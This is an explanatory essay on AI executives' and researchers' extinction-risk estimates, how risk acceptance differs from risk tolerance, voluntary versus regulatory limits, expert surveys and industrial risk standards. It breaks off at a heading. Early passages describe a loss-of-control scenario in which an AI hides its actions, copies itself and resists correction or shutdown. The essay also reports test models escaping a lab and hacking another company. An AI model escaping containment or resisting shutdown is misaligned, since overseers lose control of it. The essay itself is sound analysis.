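# Voluntary restraint and coercive regulation when AI leaders accept catastrophic risk

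## What does it mean to accept a catastrophic risk, and who could limit it?

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could lead to human extinction. The best-known example is the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three run frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached, and their companies continued to build AI after they signed.

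Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, remarked on how unusual this was: executives were racing to build a technology faster than their competitors while calling it gravely dangerous and asking for tighter regulation of it. Whether they were being inconsistent is harder to say than it looks, because a signature on that sentence commits the signer to very little. Two months earlier more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had called for a six-month pause on the largest models. Altman had criticised their letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The May statement contained no pause and no other measure. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message. So a person could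 sign while putting the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%, and while wanting a ban, a licence or no new law at all. (Altman did support government licences for the makers of the most advanced models.)

Extinction is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad paths to it. The first is deliberate misuse, in which people who intend harm use AI to supply skills they lack. AI could guide someone with no training through making a pathogen, for example, or let a small group attack a country's infrastructure all at once. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* recounts that in 2025 several companies strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological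 weapons. The second path is loss of control, which needs no malicious person. A company might train a system to carry out long projects unaided, and the system might acquire goals that differ from the ones its makers had in mind. Correction or shutdown would then get in the way of those goals, so a capable enough system might hide its actions, copy itself to other computers and gain access to money or machinery until nobody could stop it. If AI systems also do the research that produces their successors, this could happen faster than people can check each new model. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) describes a small instance of AI escaping containment, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its test models had left a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system.

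### Estimating, tolerating, accepting, imposing

People often say that AI executives "accept" a risk of catastrophe. "Accept" can refer to four separate things: how likely they think the catastrophe is, how much risk they would tolerate, what they choose to do given their options, and whom they expose to the risk.

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for the public by Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, breaks any risk estimate into an event, its probability and the severity of its consequences. People in AI circles tend to reduce all three to one figure, "p(doom)", which is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They define the event differently. Some mean that every human dies, while others, as Axios points out, include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's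 loss of control over society. They also use different time spans, so two people who both say 10% may be thinking of different disasters in different decades.

There is also no record of past cases from which to estimate a p(doom). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts the failure rate of a familiar component, which engineers can infer from long experience, with experts' guesses about a new type of component, which need constant revision. A p(doom) is a rather extreme example of the second kind of estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given figures of his own, told CNN that anyone who does so is making "a wild guess". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the stronger claim in its title. The objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but companies and governments have to decide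 what to do whether or not they have a trustworthy number. The precautionary principle in European law exists for roughly this situation. It allows measures against a danger that scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect but cannot yet establish.

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a harm that someone would accept in return for the expected benefits. It depends on what a person values, so evidence about AI cannot settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between pessimism, the belief that bad outcomes are more probable than is most plausible, and caution, the choice to steer away from the worst outcomes even when this lowers expected value. An optimist can therefore be very cautious. Formal risk management also separates beliefs about a risk from the choice to accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and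 colleagues, 2026) describes a risk analysis stage for estimating likelihood and consequences, and a risk evaluation stage for deciding whether the result is acceptable.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies' policies mostly did not state how much risk the companies would tolerate. No developer had explicitly set a tolerance in the form the paper recommends, such as a maximum yearly probability of a specified disaster. The paper argues that each company still has an implicit tolerance, which follows from the safeguards the company chooses, and that outsiders mostly cannot work out what it is.

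Accepting a risk, in the sense that matters most for AI, means going ahead because the alternative looks worse. A patient who agrees to an operation that kills one person in ten has no general willingness to run one-in-ten risks of death. The untreated disease is simply more dangerous. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, built their analysis on this point. Acceptable-risk problems are choices between alternatives, they concluded, so no single number can express the risk that a society finds acceptable. It follows that someone can accept a risk far above their own tolerance, if they believe every other option is worse. (The Health and Safety Executive used the words differently. For its officials, tolerating a risk meant living with it for the sake of benefits while trying to reduce it further,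 and an "acceptable" risk was one that people would take pretty well as it stood. Few of the executives who signed the 2023 statement would call AI risk acceptable in that sense.)

The patient, however, is risking his own life, whereas imposing a risk means exposing other people to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes risks that a person takes voluntarily from risks that others impose, with or without that person's agreement. In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The Health and Safety Executive gave the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while people further away share the benefits. In 1963, water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people.

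Human extinction would be an odd externality because the developers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But each developer is risking some eight billion lives besides their own, and the developers' exposure to the risk does not mean that other people have consented to it.

An absolute right not to be exposed to risk would make ordinary life impossible, since nobody could drive if every pedestrian held a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers reciprocity as one justification for imposing risk without consent. Drivers, for example, may endanger each other within a system that benefits them all. This fits frontier AI badly because hardly anyone can expose the developers to a similar risk in return, so a defence of the developers would have to rest on benefits that reach the people at risk. The Health and Safety Executive observed that people demand far lower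 levels for risks that others impose on them than for risks they choose to take. It also held that the decision to run a major risk of this kind belongs to public discussion and representative institutions. Many AI specialists seem to agree that companies should not set the limit alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

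People with the same p(doom) can differ in how much risk they would tolerate, whether they keep building AI, and who they think should decide. The person who tolerates less risk may even be the one who keeps building. In an invented case, Ruth and Oskar are engineers at the same company, and both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the company goes ahead with its next models. Ruth would tolerate one in a thousand at most. She stays in her job because she expects that a less careful rival would otherwise fill the gap and raise the chance to 15%, though she thinks no company has the right to make this choice for the public. Oskar would tolerate 20% for the sake of the diseases AI might cure. He resigns because he believes that waiting five years would bring the same cures at a risk of 2%. He sees nothing wrong with companies deciding alone, since everybody would share the cures.

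Fischhoff and colleagues warned that facts often can't be cleanly separated from values, because values influence which facts people look for. Ruth's salary, for example, depends on her continuing to believe in that 15%, which could influence the evidence she looks for.

### From a company's own policy to a ban

Possible limits on the risk range from a document that a company writes for itself to an outright ban. The table gives the typical form of each limit.

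| Response | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The company | The company, sometimes with testers it invites | Criticism; the company may rewrite the policy |
| Joint pledge | Several companies, often at a government's request | Often nobody officially; researchers and journalists try | Bad publicity |
| Industry code | A trade or standards body | That body, or auditors it approves | Anything from nothing to expulsion |
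| Co-regulation | Lawmakers set the duty; an agreed code says how to meet it | A regulator | Penalties for failing the duty |
| Disclosure law | Lawmakers | A regulator, and anyone who reads the disclosures | Penalties for silence or falsehood, not for running the risk |
| Licensing | Lawmakers and a regulator | A regulator, before the activity starts and during it | Loss of the licence, so the activity must stop |
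| Prohibition | Lawmakers, or states by treaty | Regulators, police or international inspectors | Shutdown and prosecution |

Company policies, joint pledges and industry codes are voluntary in that no law obliges a company to sign up. From co-regulation downwards the rules are coercive, because penalties back them or someone can block the activity. The order is only approximate, since a code whose owner can shut a company out of its market may constrain a company more than a disclosure law with small fines, and a licence requirement does little if the regulator never refuses a licence.

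Frontier AI already has examples of the weaker forms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are safety frameworks, company documents that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Sixteen companies made a joint pledge to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Hassabis has called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models, and Gold reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. Such a body could produce an industry code, or half of a co-regulation scheme if a law backed it.

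Nuclear power is the clearest model for licensing. The Health and Safety Executive could refuse or withdraw a plant's licence. Industry nominated some members of the commission that oversaw the Executive, but the law barred the commission from instructing it on any particular licence.

Who writes a rule can matter a good deal, because even one phrase can determine which companies it covers. In July 2023 the White House pledge covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so a company some way behind the leaders could have released one new model after another without the promise ever applying. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records this change and describes the advantages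 of voluntary measures. Companies can try different ways of meeting a promise, pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. But a company can also decline to join, or keep only part of its promise, without penalty. Often nobody monitors compliance, so the public may believe that a company is acting when it has changed nothing. Even a sincere company may be unable to act when a measure requires others to act at the same time, because a promise is less likely than a law to change a whole market.

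### Two questions inside the word "needed"

Arguments over whether AI regulation is "needed" tend to run two questions together. Would voluntary measures be enough? And would coercive measures do better?

Judging whether voluntary restraint is enough requires choosing a risk tolerance and deciding whose tolerance counts, while judging whether it is better than regulation requires only comparing the two. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that voluntary restraint would bring a 10% risk down to 4%. That is not enough by Ruth's standard of one in a thousand. But if a badly designed licensing law drove the work to less careful companies abroad and left the risk at 6%, the law would be worse than voluntary restraint. Now suppose that voluntary restraint would bring the risk down to one in two thousand and a good law would bring it to one in ten thousand. Voluntary restraint would then be enough for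 Ruth, and the law would still be safer, though whether the added safety would justify the law's burdens is a separate question. Evidence that companies break their promises therefore doesn't show that any given statute would work, nor does evidence that a statute would backfire show that companies can manage on their own.

The comparison also depends on which options are considered, which Fischhoff and colleagues thought was the controlling factor in many decisions about acceptable risk. "Regulation" might mean a duty to publish test results or a worldwide ban on training larger models, and these would fail in different ways. Voluntary restraint and regulation also don't exclude one another. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, a co-founder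 of OpenAI who signed their letter, added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In the 2023 White House pledge, companies said they intended to keep their voluntary commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

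## What have AI executives and researchers said about the risk?

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put numbers on the risk, but neither figure is clearly a probability of extinction. On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei gave a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has collected executives' remarks on the subject, quotes the rest of the answer. Amodei was including models going wrong by themselves, misuse by people or states, conflicts provoked by AI, and any other way society might fail to cope. His figure would therefore cover a war that AI helped to start and that killed a billion people, even though humanity survived. He gave no time limit. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly", an even vaguer outcome, at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate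 breaks containment*. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from June 2025, treats his 10 to 25% as the chance that AI wipes out the species.

Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has compiled his later remarks. In September 2023 he told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", and at a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he spoke of a "10-20% chance AI goes bad". The 2024 remark doesn't mention deaths, so the 10-20% figure may not be an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

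Sam Altman has talked about the danger since before OpenAI existed. His best-known remarks include no percentages, and they have shifted from alarm to reassurance and back. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his reasoning that such a machine probably wouldn't care about people either way, and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. In June 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was presumably half joking, though taken literally the remark puts the risk above 50%. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", without saying how likely it was. By late 2023 he was saying "I actually don't think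 we're all going to go extinct", and the only risk he named in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. In 2025 he expected the transition to feel "impressive but manageable". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* paraphrases him and other OpenAI leaders as warning in early September 2026 that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind tends to talk about severity. In October 2023 he said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 he compared AI with nuclear energy, useful but potentially "terribly destructive". He gave no probability or date in either remark. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. A few months later he said on a podcast that he was optimistic about p(doom) even though "the underlying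 risk is actually pretty high", because the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. He was distinguishing the risk if nobody responds from the risk that remains after people respond. Most people who quote a p(doom) don't specify which they mean.

Some senior figures put the risk near zero. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S." in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01%. He argued that worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could wait until somebody had at least some idea of how to build a machine cleverer than a house cat. That argument needs rechecking as AI improves. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions that by September 2026 people were using AI to answer mathematical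 problems that had been open for decades, although mathematics does not test the abilities cats have. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk, a narrower claim that is compatible with a large risk in ten years.

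### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. In a post on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were locked in a race to reach superintelligence first.

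Coxon's post described what other people believed and gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend.) He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that the figure was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he later said the risk from the models available today was low. Much of the commentary omitted these two qualifications.

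Hubinger's estimate is much more specific than Amodei's or Musk's, because he specified literal extinction within ten years. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article still misreported it, giving the deadline as "this decade". That seems to combine Coxon's date with Hubinger's number, and it shortens the period by more than half.

Two of Hubinger's colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon. Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but repeated that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

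Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, warned of a different event, loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". He put no number on either outcome, and he spoke of most people dying, not everyone.

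More insiders gave figures that autumn, when Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes an older, often-quoted figure from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The table compares the main estimates.

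| Who and when | Estimate | Of what | Within what period | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not given | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse and conflict | Not given | Lovely |
| Musk, 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | Not given | Future of Life Institute |
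| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Axios |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | All humans die | Ten years | Axios |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | All humans die | Ten years | International Business Times |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | Not given | SMARTmania |
| Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | Not given | SMARTmania |

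Lists of p(doom) figures usually omit the third and fourth columns, and they sometimes differ on the second. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives it as 50%.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had issued similar warnings several times since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained in a post that safety had taken second place to products. That post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. This time politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury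 minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to public anger about data centres, which had grown sharply during 2026, and part to an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Cascades can form around true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the risk.

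### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics accuse both Anthropic and OpenAI of fear marketing more generally. They argue that frightening talk raises a company's valuation by making its product sound powerful, and that it invites regulation that the biggest firms can handle but smaller rivals can't. Even Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

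Coxon's case does not fit the theory well. He left Anthropic after four months with none of his shares, which would have started to vest at six months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so if alarm raises valuations, even his attack on OpenAI might make him money. But someone who wanted to profit from frightening people about Anthropic would surely have waited the two months. He also weakened his own story by admitting that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that the pressure would make it do so later.

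All of this concerns one man's motives. Hubinger kept his job, and the executives have far more at stake than either man, so their sincerity needs separate evidence. The dates of the executives' remarks provide some. Altman was at his gloomiest in 2015, when he had no AI product to sell, and Lovely notes that he played down extinction as OpenAI got closer to profitability. Amodei followed a similar course. Asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, he said that he had never liked the term and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". If warnings of doom were good advertising, both men should have become gloomier as their companies had more to sell. The return of alarm in September 2026, just before Anthropic's listing, fits the marketing theory better. Coxon's explanation is that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. Outsiders can't check this, although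 Marks's remark about senior employees is consistent with it.

A company could also exploit a justified fear, so proof of a marketing motive would not lower the risk. Estimates from people with nothing to sell are more useful for judging it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and most of the researchers in the surveys discussed below are not selling a frontier model.

### Going ahead, stopping and taking part

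The table covers only estimates of the risk. Remarks about how much risk is tolerable are scarcer and mostly indirect. Bengio came close to stating his tolerance in March 2026, when he told Canada's House of Commons that it is "not acceptable" to deploy models that could evade human control. By contrast, Lovely reports, citing several sources, that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has privately dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist", because he sees superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. If the report is accurate, Page's tolerance is almost unlimited, even though his estimate of the risk may be no lower than Hinton's.

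In 2016, Zuckerberg argued for proceeding with AI. He said that people built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would ever have built a plane if they had put safety first. The analogy works for accidents that leave survivors who can learn from them. This includes most of what can go wrong with AI, but not the outcome Hubinger described.

Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. Nanda, who calls his own figure of 10% absurdly high, stays at DeepMind because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and he told Palisade he would leave if he stopped believing that. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how trapped they are by one another and could simply stop on their own. In October 2025, Peng Zhang, chief executive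 of the Chinese developer Z.ai, went further than his American counterparts had by signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. It also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems that can improve themselves. OpenAI's condition applies only to deployment, so a developer could meet it while building such a system in the laboratory. OpenAI's test models were in the laboratory when they escaped in July 2026.

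Amodei gave the fullest answer in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make the risk "very small". He supports slowing AI development but considers a halt infeasible. He also thinks a halt is undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits of AI are great. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

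Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, but a forecast can still be meaningful. The chance of a fatal car crash depends on how people drive, and insurers estimate it from how people actually drive. Amodei's 10–25% estimate included misuse and society's failure to cope, both of which depend on human choices. "Very small" is his estimate for a world in which people choose well, which is consistent with a 25% estimate for the world he expects.

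The promise to stop is weaker than it sounds, because a person can think safe AI is possible and still put the chance that the industry fails to build it at 25% or higher. Read literally, the promise could let Anthropic continue at a risk of 25% or 60% without meeting its condition for stopping. Amodei may well intend something stricter, such as a belief that Anthropic itself can build safe AI in practice. But the sentence gives no probability, and Anthropic decides whether its own beliefs have changed.

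### What the surveys measured

Insiders who speak up are a self-selected group. Palisade, for example, found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the best-known survey of a broader group. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The team randomly gave each participant one of three questions about extinction. Almost everyone also answered a broader question, dividing 100% probability among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that machines will one day outperform people at every task.

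| What participants estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

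Journalists can therefore quote a mean of 9%, 14%, 16% or 19% from one survey and be accurate each time. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI also gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce between random groups of this size. Mentioning a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

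AI Impacts ran a newer round of its survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a response rate of 10%, with 1,580 people in the final analysis. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of participants gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These answers predate the events of 2026. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find participants.

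Critics worry about the low response rates because people who fear AI might be more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed a "doomer" perspective. It also reports that AI Impacts has received money from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on AI risk.

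AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly good reply to the concern about response bias. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions drove few people away. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median estimate as everyone else. Some bias surely remains, but it would have to be enormous to change the overall conclusion. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, their true share of the field in 2024 would still be about 26%, rather than 51%.

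Vague wording is a more serious problem. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also covers futures in which people survive, and AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total probability. In a separate study, a group of college graduates gave probabilities of AI extinction almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts answers that nobody seems to have replicated this, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. The surveys are still much better evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously than that the risk is 5% or 10%.

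Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience nearly the same extinction question. The audience had come to hear Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and their median answer was about 50% before the talk and 70% after it. Kestin and Soares had also told them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the answers, like Pichai's underlying risk, leave out the human response.

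Estimates are higher for less severe events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert on a forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Those who named something else could still consider extinction a real possibility, since a person who thinks it 5% likely may worry more about disinformation.

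For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at one large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought that people generally overstate such risks. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and others as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried were also the least familiar with the field's basic ideas. Of all participants, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Field suspects that better explanations would change minds. But the cause could equally run the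 other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The sample was also small, and most of the safety researchers in it came from a fellowship on AI safety.

Participants in these surveys were asked how likely a disaster is or how fast AI should develop, but not what the highest probability of disaster they would accept is. Field asked when people should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and 23% of his participants answered as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced AI to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears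 to be the same poll but reports that more than half would slow or stop this development.

People's preferences about the speed of AI progress are a poor guide to how much risk they would accept. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of participants would have been most optimistic about the future if AI progressed faster, and the same share preferred slower progress. The group's median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome was 10%. Those who wanted faster progress may accept a 10% risk for the sake of the benefits, but they may instead put the risk near zero or think that faster progress would reduce it.

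## How much risk would other industries, economists and the public accept?

Regulators of older dangerous industries have had to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question that surveys of AI researchers leave out, and some have published their answers as numbers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did so in unusual detail in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which divides risks into three regions. HSE considers risks in the top region unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom region are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. HSE tolerates the risks in between if whoever creates them keeps them as low as is reasonably practicable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues write in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the document widely. The table compares HSE's limits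 with well-known ones from nuclear power and aviation.

| Whose limit | What it limits | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | A worker's risk of death from the job | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | A member of the public's risk of death from an activity that others impose | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
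| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per year of operation |
| US and European aviation regulators | A technical failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

The rows are hard to compare because their units differ. Core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979 without causing any immediate deaths. The aviation figure applies to each possible failure separately. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 such possible failures, so the total is one in ten million per flight hour, or about 1 in 2,500 a year for a plane that flies 4,000 hours. That is strict for a machine carrying hundreds of people, but it is far higher than one in a billion a year.

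Most industries are far safer than these limits require. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and related trades died on the job, and gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year. HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable.

### Why the odds must fall as the death toll rises

The limit for accidents with 50 deaths began as a political decision about a cluster of industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE based the limit on that judgment, using a graph of how often accidents kill at least a given number of people.

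Part of the demand for lower odds follows from arithmetic. An accident that kills 500 people has to be ten times rarer than one that kills 50 to cause the same average number of deaths per year. Some countries are stricter. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites requires accidents with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer, so it treats one accident with 100 deaths as much worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each. One reason to be stricter is that a large disaster can destroy a whole community, including the people who would have helped the survivors. It can also wreck public trust in an industry or a government. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, tells inspectors to allow for "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

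Extending even the milder rule from 50 deaths to eight billion would give a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. That number is not a serious standard for AI, because HSE warned that its criteria might not hold even for burst dams. But the reasons for worrying more about large accidents apply fully to extinction, which would leave nobody to recover.

### A 10% risk by these standards

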